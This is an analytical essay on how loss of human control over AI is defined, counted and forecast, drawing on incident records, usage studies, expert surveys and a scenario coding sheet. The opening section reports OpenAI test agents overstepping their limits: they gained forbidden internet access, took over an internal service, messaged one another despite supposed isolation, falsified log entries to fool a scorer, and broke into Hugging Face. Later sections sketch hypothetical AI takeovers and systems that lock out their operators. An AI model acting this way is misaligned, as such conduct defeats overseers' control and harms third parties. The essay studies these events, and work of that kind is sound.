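In three incidents in May, June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing did things the company had not authorised. The best known is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes all three. The evaluation organisation METR sent two investigators to the company, and Redwood Research sent a third. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their account of the July events.

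By 26 May, agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had meant to deny them. An internal team noticed some of this access around the same time, and saw agents leaving messages for one another.

From 26 June, agents under evaluation held administrator-level control of an internal software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July.

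Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face and began containment on 20 July, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

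| Definition | Internet access, May | Control of an internal service, June–July | Hugging Face break-in, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code, with the market-impact test | No | No | Probably not |
| Safety Report, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No | No | No |
| SB 53, loss-of-control clause | No | No | No |
| SB 53, deception clause | Probably not | Unclear | Arguable |
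| Stix and colleagues' classes | Deviation | Deviation | Probably Deviation |

All three incidents meet the EU Code's literal wording because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, although it could apparently still shut them down and did so once it decided to. The Code defines a risk, not an event, so a coder has to treat each incident as that risk coming true.

The Safety Report's definition is harder to apply than its three "No" entries suggest. For several days in July, nobody was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody had tried and failed to stop them either. Coders will therefore judge the agents to have been outside human control if they ask whether anyone exercised it, but not if they ask whether anyone could have. Either way, the definition's recovery clause rules out loss of control, because OpenAI began containment within about a day of noticing. The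 Singapore Consensus also gives a "No", though it treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning.

People regained control quickly on 5 July, but within three days agents had found another way out. A rule that measures only how fast people regain control does not account for whether they keep it.

California's loss-of-control clause does not apply because nobody is known to have been hurt. The deception clause is harder to judge. Agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small-scale. But Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. A coder would have to decide three points on which reasonable lawyers could disagree: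 whether a scorer is part of the developer's monitoring, whether a test of hacking ability was "designed" to produce deception, and whether the episode showed a greater catastrophic risk.

The incidents also show that the active and passive forms can occur together. The agents actively got around OpenAI's controls, but the human response in June was partly passive, because staff saw the activity and let it continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

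The July break-in weakens the 2026 Safety Report's judgement, made in February, that AI agents lacked the capacity for the sustained autonomous operation that loss of control would require. During the break-in, hundreds of agents kept joint projects going for days, assigned one another work and took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. This falls short of the report's definition of loss of control, but the gap is smaller than it was in February.

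The number recorded also depends on how a coder counts. The May, June and July events involved the same company, related tests and the same internal service, so a coder could record them as three incidents or as one lasting from May to July. Counting the participating agents instead would give about 700 for the July attack alone.

### What incident records miss

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July. A database of AI incidents compiled on 17 July could not have attributed the break-in to OpenAI. If OpenAI had never made the connection, the break-in might have stayed in the records as an ordinary cyberattack.

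The motive recorded for an incident can also change. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the early explanation that agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Both motives amount to cheating, but a dataset that coded intent from the first reports would have needed correcting within weeks.

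METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major companies. Better logs would make counts of active loss more complete, but they would probably still miss some cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* warns that people may be unable to detect the most severe cases after deployment, attribute them to an AI system or recover from them. Incident databases are therefore most reliable for failures that people can recognize and recover from.

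Better logging would help much less with erosion. People file incident reports about events they consider abnormal. When a ministry accepts an AI system's draft for the hundredth time, the system has worked as intended, so there is nothing to report. If the last official who could have written the draft retires that year, the personnel office may record it, but an AI incident database will not. The parliament could have no entry in all fifteen years until the session in which it failed to write a budget. Even then, journalists might describe the failure as political rather than as an AI failure.

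A low incident count is also ambiguous evidence about whether human control is eroding. People who check an AI system's work closely find and report more errors than people who have stopped checking. Reported incidents could therefore fall because the systems improved or because oversight declined.

### What conversations show about disempowerment

Usage data can show patterns that nobody would report as an incident. The largest study of this kind, Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), used automated tools to analyse about 1.5 million consumer conversations with its assistant, Claude. It looked for "situational disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to leave people less able to judge or act for themselves.

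The study distinguished three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion occurs when a conversation risks giving the user false beliefs, as when Claude confirms an unfounded suspicion of persecution. Value judgement distortion occurs when the user adopts Claude's moral verdicts, for example on whether a partner is manipulative. Action distortion occurs when the user acts in ways that do not reflect their own values, for example by sending a personal message that Claude wrote in full.

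| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder forms were much more common, occurring in roughly one in 50 to 70 conversations. Rates were highest in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment rose over time. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly than others, which is a problem for a company that relies on user feedback to improve its products.

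The rates are low, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. At a rate of one in 1,300, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The study measured potential, and in most cases could not establish what users believed or did afterwards. It relied on an automated classifier's judgements and sampled only one company's consumer product. It also assessed each conversation separately, so a person who asked for a little more help each week might never produce one that looked severe.

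The choice of unit also matters in other usage data. According to OpenAI figures cited in the 2026 Safety Report, 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03 percent of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 700 million weekly users, 0.15 percent would be about a million people. The rate per user is five times the rate per message for the same service.

Most of these measures concern individuals, but erosion also affects institutions. When a finance official uses AI to draft a spending plan, the conversation may be calm, accurate and useful, and a classifier would have no reason to flag it even if the ministry had stopped training people to do the work. Consumer data may not include such conversations at all, and outside researchers have limited access to usage data.

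Usage data also don't measure what people can still do without AI. The 2026 Safety Report describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6 percent lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Logs from the diagnostic system would have shown doctors using it as intended, so researchers could detect the decline only by testing the doctors without the system.

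Other kinds of records sometimes show a gradual change earlier. The Singapore Consensus cites an analysis of an online forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. The forum gave an early signal because the people affected noticed a change in themselves and wrote about it. When a parliament slowly loses a skill, there may be no one who notices the change and writes about it.

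The 2026 Safety Report mentions a more direct method, in which organisations periodically test staff or run "reliance drills" to find out whether they depend too much on AI. A ministry could withdraw its AI system for a week each year and record how much of the work its staff completed. If that amount fell over the years, it would be evidence that human control was eroding, even if the incident log was empty and every user was satisfied.

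## How question wording changes expert estimates

Incident records contain no confirmed case of a permanent, worldwide loss of control, so estimates of its likelihood come mostly from asking experts. Their answers depend partly on how the question is worded. Some of the best evidence for this comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods still lists those results as "coming soon".

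### Three versions of one question

Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They gave each respondent one of three versions of the question at random.

| Cause named | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
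| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome. Someone might also use an obedient AI system to build a weapon. The question about inability to control AI therefore describes a narrower event than the general question, and it would be inconsistent to give the narrower event a higher probability. Yet its median was twice as high, and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the groups should have held similar views. The difference in means is probably not due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.5 points. The narrower question also had the higher mean and median in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version.

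Naming a mechanism may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated the probability of extinction *if* people could not control AI, which would be larger.

Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean, as one would expect, but by an amount small enough to be chance.

The choice of statistic matters more than any of these changes in wording. For the general question, half of the respondents gave 5 percent or less, but a minority gave very high figures, which pulled the mean up to 16 percent. A journalist could accurately report either number as the view of AI researchers.

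All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the experiment cannot show how respondents divided their probability between the two. AI Impacts acknowledges this and thinks the share for extinction may be low, partly because some respondents wrote in other risks. The data therefore do not support a headline about a "5 percent chance of extinction". Someone worried about an engineered pandemic and someone worried about humans slowly and peacefully losing influence could both have answered 5 percent.

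Nearly all respondents also answered a question in which they assumed that AI would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. This is surprising, because assuming such powerful AI should, if anything, raise the risk. Having to assign probability to good outcomes as well may have discouraged very high answers, or some respondents may have counted disempowerment as bad rather than extremely bad.

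Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed extinction. The drop in the mean partly supports this criticism. However, the median stayed at 5 percent when respondents could also choose good outcomes, and was also 5 percent among those who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI. The framing, or a surplus of worried respondents, therefore probably did not produce the whole result.

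The answer format may matter even more. In another study discussed by AI Impacts, researchers gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The graduates' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that the effect has been seen only once, and that a person who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5. That argument seems right for the median, but it doesn't show which format better captures what people believe.

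Wording also affects forecasts of timing. Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, because the questions also differed in other ways, including what respondents had answered beforehand.

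### The unpacking effect

People tend to give a higher total probability when they judge the parts of an event separately than when they judge the event as a whole. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who developed a theory of it in the 1990s, found that people put a lower probability on death from "natural causes" than on heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added together. Listing the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one seem to warrant its own estimate.

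Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that people permanently lose control to AI at 10 percent. When asked about each pathway separately, she gives 5 percent to seizure, 4 percent to erosion, 4 percent to handover and 3 percent to anything else, for a total of 16 percent. She learned nothing new about AI between the two answers. Either answer could be the better estimate, because she may have forgotten erosion the first time, or she may have given each pathway a few points only because it was on the list.

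Unlike double counting, the unpacking effect can remain even when the categories exclude one another.

The AI Impacts result resembles the unpacking effect, because some respondents gave one part of an event a higher probability than other respondents gave the whole event. It is not a clean test of the effect, since nobody estimated the remaining parts.

### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

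For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers directly about separate causes of existential catastrophe. Respondents assumed that such a catastrophe had occurred and divided the probability among five named scenarios and a sixth option for everything else. Three of the named scenarios involved misaligned AI systems, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse. Of the 135 researchers invited in August 2020, 75 responded.

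The median was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for "other scenarios". Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. A dataset with only the five named categories therefore could not have classified a substantial share of the catastrophes these researchers expected.

The true share could be even higher, since people tend to underweight possibilities that a list does not spell out. It is also unclear which pathways the "other" category contains. None of the five scenarios clearly covers a society that deliberately hands its future to AI, so a respondent worried about that would probably have chosen "other".

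Clarke and colleagues described the slow scenario as one in which people permanently lose "some influence over the future", while the faster scenario with many AI systems ends in extinction or the loss of *all* influence. A respondent who thought a partial loss was bad but not existential would have given the slow scenario a low estimate, however likely they thought it was.

These medians also cannot be added together. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50 percent, but the three separate medians add up to at most 37.5 percent. Suppose three researchers each put 90 percent on a different scenario and 5 percent on each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 5 percent, so the medians add up to 15 percent, although each researcher is certain that one of the three is responsible. A reader who added published medians could conclude that researchers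 doubt all three scenarios when they actually disagree strongly about which one is responsible.

The respondents had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Comparing their answers with the AI Impacts figures also requires an estimate of how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is. Someone who gives such a catastrophe a 10 percent chance and assigns 20 percent of that to "other scenarios" gives those scenarios a 2 percent chance overall.

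### One person's different figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano, whose slow scenario was among the five, published separate answers to several questions that people often treat as the same.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Most people die within 10 years of powerful AI, from a takeover or other causes | 20% |
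| AI takes over, including systems that other AI systems build later | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, and "takeover" to mean a world governed by AI systems that don't share people's values or care much about helping them. A takeover in this sense need not involve anyone dying, and he expected most people to survive in about half of takeovers.

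The 46 percent is the sum of the 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for extinction without a takeover (for instance, in a more destructive war), and 15 percent for other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that people can't undo. The total is higher than the chance of takeover because it covers more outcomes, not because of the unpacking effect.

It is hard to say how Christiano would have answered the general AI Impacts question. He could have given 22 percent for takeover, or 31 percent if he also counted extinction in wars that AI made more destructive. He said he would not describe such deaths as "from AI", but they might still count as the result of AI advances. If he counted a dystopia run by people as severe disempowerment, his answer could have been as high as 46 percent.

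His estimates also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. Without that effort, he put the chance that systems built by people would take over at about 50 percent, rather than 15 percent. He warned that his numbers were rough and that he might give 33, 50 or 66 percent for the same thing on different days. Someone who replied with similar estimates assigned a third of the total to outcomes that fitted none of the categories.

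Public statements from 2026 differ in the same ways. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10 percent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent, with no time limit in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

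Williams sounds much more pessimistic than Irving, but whether he is depends on how likely he thinks regulation is. If he expected a 50 percent chance of regulation or a slowdown, and thought either would cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall estimate would be 40 percent, lower than Irving's.

### Longer horizons and broader outcomes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger, to find out why informed people disagree about AI. The worried group were experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

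Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

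The groups were much closer when asked a broader question about how likely AI was to cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The worried group gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. On the original question, the worried group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics'.

This question changed both the horizon and the outcome, so the result doesn't show how much each change affected the estimates. If the sceptics' 30 percent came from a constant yearly risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7 percent, more than 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or mostly expect outcomes milder than extinction or collapse, or both.

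Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90 percent. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements are about the world, so better definitions would not remove them.

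The displacement question is the closest to a question about loss of control, but participants would not all have seen displacement as bad. Ryan Greenblatt commented that it was unclear whether the question would cover people who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. Two forecasters could expect the same handover and still give dates centuries apart if only one of them counted it as displacement.

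### Resolution criteria in recent panels

A resolution criterion is a rule, set in advance, for deciding what happened and which forecasts were right. It is effectively a coding rule for an event that hasn't happened yet. Forecasters need one that different people would apply the same way, which favours outcomes that are easy to count, such as deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started LEAP, a larger panel that repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The panel defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and at 5 percent and 10 percent if it is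 rapid.

Lowering the threshold of harm in the question changed experts' estimates far more than changing the pace of AI progress. At the lower threshold, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

Peaceful handovers of control would not meet either death threshold, however many occurred. The panel's question about democracy comes closer to measuring disempowerment. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The question uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to classify countries, so the answer could depend on where the index places its cutoff, as it did with the ratings of Hungary.

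| Question | What counts | Would a comfortable but permanent loss of control count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Only if the respondent considers it severe enough |
| Adversarial collaboration, by 2100 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | No |
| Adversarial collaboration, next 1,000 years | Extinction, halved population or very low well-being | No |
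| Adversarial collaboration, displacement | AI becomes the main force shaping the future | Yes |
| LEAP, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | No |
| LEAP, democracy | An index classes large democracies as authoritarian | Not unless the rating also changes |

Precise criteria can also exclude events that many people would expect to count. The LEAP experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who remembered the forecast only as "governments will restrict AI models"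 would probably have called it correct.

When an outcome is hard to count, researchers may use people's later opinions to settle it. For an earlier LEAP report, experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched events. The report's wording seemed to suggest instead that they saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But if every expert were certain that 23 of 100 panellists would choose "rapid", they would all answer 23 percent while being sure that most of the panel would not choose it. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that the Institute corrected the wording after criticism.

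Asking experts about their concerns avoids some of these difficulties but gives a different kind of answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, ranked 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth by the number of experts who named it a top concern for the next five years, but twentieth by severity. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose concerns from the full list, so the two rankings also come from different groups. Erosion and handover often begin with overreliance, so how important they appear depends on which ranking a reader uses.

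### Telling wording from disagreement

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning different versions of a question to similar people, as in the AI Impacts survey. They can also look for disagreement by asking different people the same question, provided everyone understands it the same way. Many comparisons change both the wording and the people, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in estimates.

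At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of the general AI Impacts question was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons for the gap. People had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question in a parenthesis, respondents picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the difference, but the data can't show how much.

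Agreement can be just as hard to interpret. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Its warning that the answers are not independent judgments is well founded, since the models may be repeating published surveys from their training data.

Some estimates differ because people respond differently when they don't know enough to give a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a die on which one side has a star and three others might have one. A person could reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident they are that a star *will* come up, but might answer four in six when asked whether one *could*. Similarly, one expert might report only the risk supported by good evidence, while another includes every route that nobody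 has ruled out. The first expert would probably leave out most of the erosion scenarios, which have been studied less.

Researchers could separate these effects by randomly dividing similar experts into three groups. One group would estimate the chance that people permanently lose control to AI by 2100, with no explanation of the term. A second would give a single estimate after reading that seizure, erosion and handover all count. The third would read the same definition but give separate estimates for each pathway and for a category covering anything else, with rules to prevent overlap.

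If the second group gave a higher figure than the first, some people in the first group had probably left out erosion or handover, though reading the list might also have made those pathways seem more likely to the second group. If the third group's total was higher still, that would be the unpacking effect, because the second and third groups would have had the same definition. The spread of answers within the second group would be better evidence of real disagreement than the differences between most published estimates.

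## A worked example of coding AI scenarios by explicit rules

Forecasters who give separate estimates for seizure, erosion and handover need rules for telling them apart. The rules political scientists use to classify how leaders leave office are a reasonable starting point, and the coding sheet below adapts them to AI. The sheet is an illustration, not an established dataset, and nobody has tested whether coders can use it consistently.

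| Field | Question for the coder | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | Did the decisive step breach a rule in force at the time? | Yes (name the rule), no, no applicable rule |
| Actor | Who carried out the decisive step? | AI systems, people using AI, people acting lawfully, no single actor |
| Force or deception | Did anyone block people from intervening, or mislead them? | Force, deception, both, neither |
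| Consent and its quality | Did those who lost control agree, knowing what they gave up and free to refuse? | None, partial, full, with reasons |
| Formal and actual control | Who has the right to decide at the end, and who really decides? | Two separate entries |
| Onset | When did control begin to shift? | A date or a range |
| Point of no return | When did people lose the ability to recover control? | A date, a range, or not reached |
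| Recoverability | What would recovery take? | Easy, costly, impossible, with the time and money assumed |

The decisive step is the one that moved actual control. As in Archigos, the actor is whoever carried out that step, even if someone else planned it, and the coder writes a short explanation of any code that others might dispute. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008), an earlier study using the same kind of data, recorded an irregular exit if a constitutional court later found that a leader's impeachment was unconstitutional. In legal disputes, a coder using this sheet would likewise follow a competent court's ruling where there is one.

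A coder can enter a date as a range, because many losses of control have no exact date, but should not leave it blank. When Powell and Thyne merged earlier lists of coups, they could not match 139 alleged events to a particular coup, because the lists gave no day or month and the country involved had several attempts that year.

Other researchers have also used separate fields. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some taxonomies of AI incidents classify the cause and others the harm, and the AI Incident Database hosts several of them instead of choosing one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each type of risk on seven dimensions. It codes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents, but enters "variable" for whether people or AI systems cause it. That is reasonable for a whole type of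 risk, but someone coding a particular case has to record who acted. Coding the whole type as unintentional also excludes transfers of control that people deliberately carried out over decades.

The grid failure is an easy first case. The AI system broke a rule by locking out authorised operators, who had not consented. The company kept formal control throughout, but the system had actual control for six hours. Recovery was easy, and the scenario never reached the point of no return. Only the force field is hard to code, since nobody was hurt. Under the sheet's rules, the lockout counts as force because it stopped people from intervening.

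### Six scenarios, coded

Most of the six scenarios below are simplified versions of ones discussed earlier, with invented dates. In the first, one AI system starts hiding its abilities in year 0 and openly takes over in year 2. In the second, a president uses AI-controlled troops to close parliament, and five years later the AI systems ignore his order to shut down. In the third, companies and governments deploy many AI systems from year 0, a crisis in year 8 sets off a cascade of failures, and people never regain control.

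The fourth is the parliament that last wrote a budget unaided in year 4 and failed to write one in year 15. The fifth is Christiano's slow drift, in which AI systems pursue measurable targets at the expense of what people want. In the last scenario, 60 percent of a country's voters approve a permanent transfer of government to AI systems. The transfer takes effect a year later, and nobody can revoke it. An asterisk marks a cell that careful coders could dispute.

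| Field | Takeover by one system | President's coup | Automation cascade | Parliament's budget | Slow drift | Irrevocable referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | Yes | Yes | Yes* | No | No applicable rule* | No* |
| Actor | One AI system | President, later AI systems | Many AI systems* | Members of parliament | No single actor | Voters |
| Force or deception | Both | Force | Force* | Neither | Deception* | Neither |
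| Consent | None | None | Partial | Partial, poorly informed | Partial, under pressure* | Partial, from a majority* |
| Formal control at the end | Governments | President | Governments | Parliament | Governments and owners | AI systems |
| Actual control at the end | AI system | AI systems | AI systems* | AI systems* | Unclear* | AI systems |
| Onset | Year 0 | Year 0 | Year 0* | Year 0* | No clear date* | Year 0 |
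| Point of no return | Years 0–2 | Year 0 for citizens, years 0–5 for the president* | Year 8* | Years 4–15, or not reached* | Unknown* | Year 1 |
| Recoverability | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Costly* | Unclear* | Impossible |

A system that sends ships to the wrong harbour in the cascade has failed without breaking a rule. A system that later stops engineers from removing it has broken a rule if an operator's instruction counts as one. By that standard, a chatbot that ignores a request has broken a rule too, so coders need to record whether the rule was an instruction, a law or a constitution. A coder who thinks the accidents caused most of the damage would enter "no single actor" and "neither" in the next two fields. The point of no return could also be earlier than year 8 if people could not have removed the systems even in calm conditions.

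In the slow drift, no single crime transfers control, which is why the table records that no rule applied. A lawyer might reply that competition and election laws applied all along but nobody enforced them. It is also unclear how much the advisers' deception of investors matters when competition is pushing everyone the same way. Actual control is unclear because owners and officials still get some of what they want.

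Whether the referendum broke a rule depends on the country's constitution, which might forbid voters from binding their successors. Consent is partial because 40 percent voted no and later generations had no vote. Some people would not consider the outcome bad. A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, who had earlier written that a peaceful AI takeover would be good, distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind in which people willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes. Someone with this view could accept every code in the referendum column, because the sheet records that the transfer is permanent but not whether it is harmful.

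The president's coup needs two entries in some fields, because the citizens and the president lose control at different times. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* mentions the term "control inversion" for the president's kind of loss, in which AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. A full dataset should probably give each loss its own row.

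The codes "costly" and "not reached" for the parliament apply if the coder allows two years and a training budget for recovery. If the coder allows only a month, recovery is impossible.

### What separate fields add to a single label

Once the fields are filled in, a researcher can apply any definition without coding the scenarios again. If a loss of control requires both a broken rule and no possibility of recovery, three of the six scenarios count: the takeover, the coup and the cascade. If it requires only that recovery is impossible, the referendum also counts. A third definition might require a gap between formal and actual control, which would include the parliament but exclude the referendum, where the AI systems hold both. The voters in the referendum have arguably lost more than the parliament has, so a definition based only on hidden shifts of power would exclude one of the largest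 losses.

Separate categories can also reveal causes that a combined category hides. Goemans studied 2,130 leaders between 1919 and 2003, first treating all exits alike and then separating regular from irregular ones. National income per person had no significant effect on whether leaders lost office in the combined analysis, but the separate analysis found that leaders of richer countries were significantly less likely to be removed irregularly. Leaders who had held office before were less likely to leave regularly but more likely to be removed irregularly, and the combined analysis showed only the average of these two effects.

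The drawback is complexity, because eight fields with three codes each allow 6,561 combinations. That is far more than the number of detailed scenarios anyone has written, so forecasters would still have to group cases before estimating anything. More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree 90 percent of the time on each field, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all eight in only 43 percent of cases.

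### One hundred invented futures

Suppose forecasters could see 100 equally likely futures. AI systems seize power in 4 of them, and people using AI seize it in 3. Human control erodes in 8, people irrevocably hand it over in 5, and none of these happens in the other 80. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of the real risk.

| What counts as loss of control | Futures counted | Risk |
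|---|---|---|
| Seizure by AI systems | 4 | 4% |
| Any seizure, including by people using AI | 4 + 3 | 7% |
| Any seizure or erosion | 4 + 3 + 8 | 15% |
| Any seizure, erosion or irrevocable handover | 4 + 3 + 8 + 5 | 20% |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, even though everyone agrees on what happens in each future. Someone concerned only with AI ending up in charge might use another definition that excludes seizures of power by humans and includes everything else, which gives 17 percent.

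Published work differs in this way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* assesses only cases in which power-seeking AI systems actively undermine control and no human intended this. At most 4 of the 100 futures would qualify, and fewer if someone had deliberately set one of the systems loose.

Suppose a second coder disagrees with the first about four of the eight futures coded as erosion. The effect depends on how the second coder classifies those four.

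| Second coder's label for the 4 disputed futures | AI seizure | Any seizure | Seizure or erosion | All three pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion, as the first coder has it | 4% | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| No loss of control | 4% | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Handover | 4% | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| AI seizure | 8% | 11% | 15% | 20% |

The broadest definition is the most stable when coders agree that control was lost and disagree only about how, but it is less stable when they disagree about whether any control was lost. The 80 uneventful futures are a particular concern because there are so many. If the second coder found erosion in just one in ten of them, the total would rise from 20 to 28 percent.

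A low figure may therefore be more reproducible than a high one without being a better estimate of the danger people care about. AI seizures are probably easier to recognise than erosions, but counting seizures does not measure how likely the other outcomes are.

### Measuring agreement between coders

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two coders label the same way, but it can be very misleading for rare categories. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed on 97 percent of the records about whether the response involved protections against conflicts of interest, mostly because both left that label off nearly every record. At least one annotator applied the label to 10 records, but both applied it to only one of them.

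Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, given how often each coder uses the label:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

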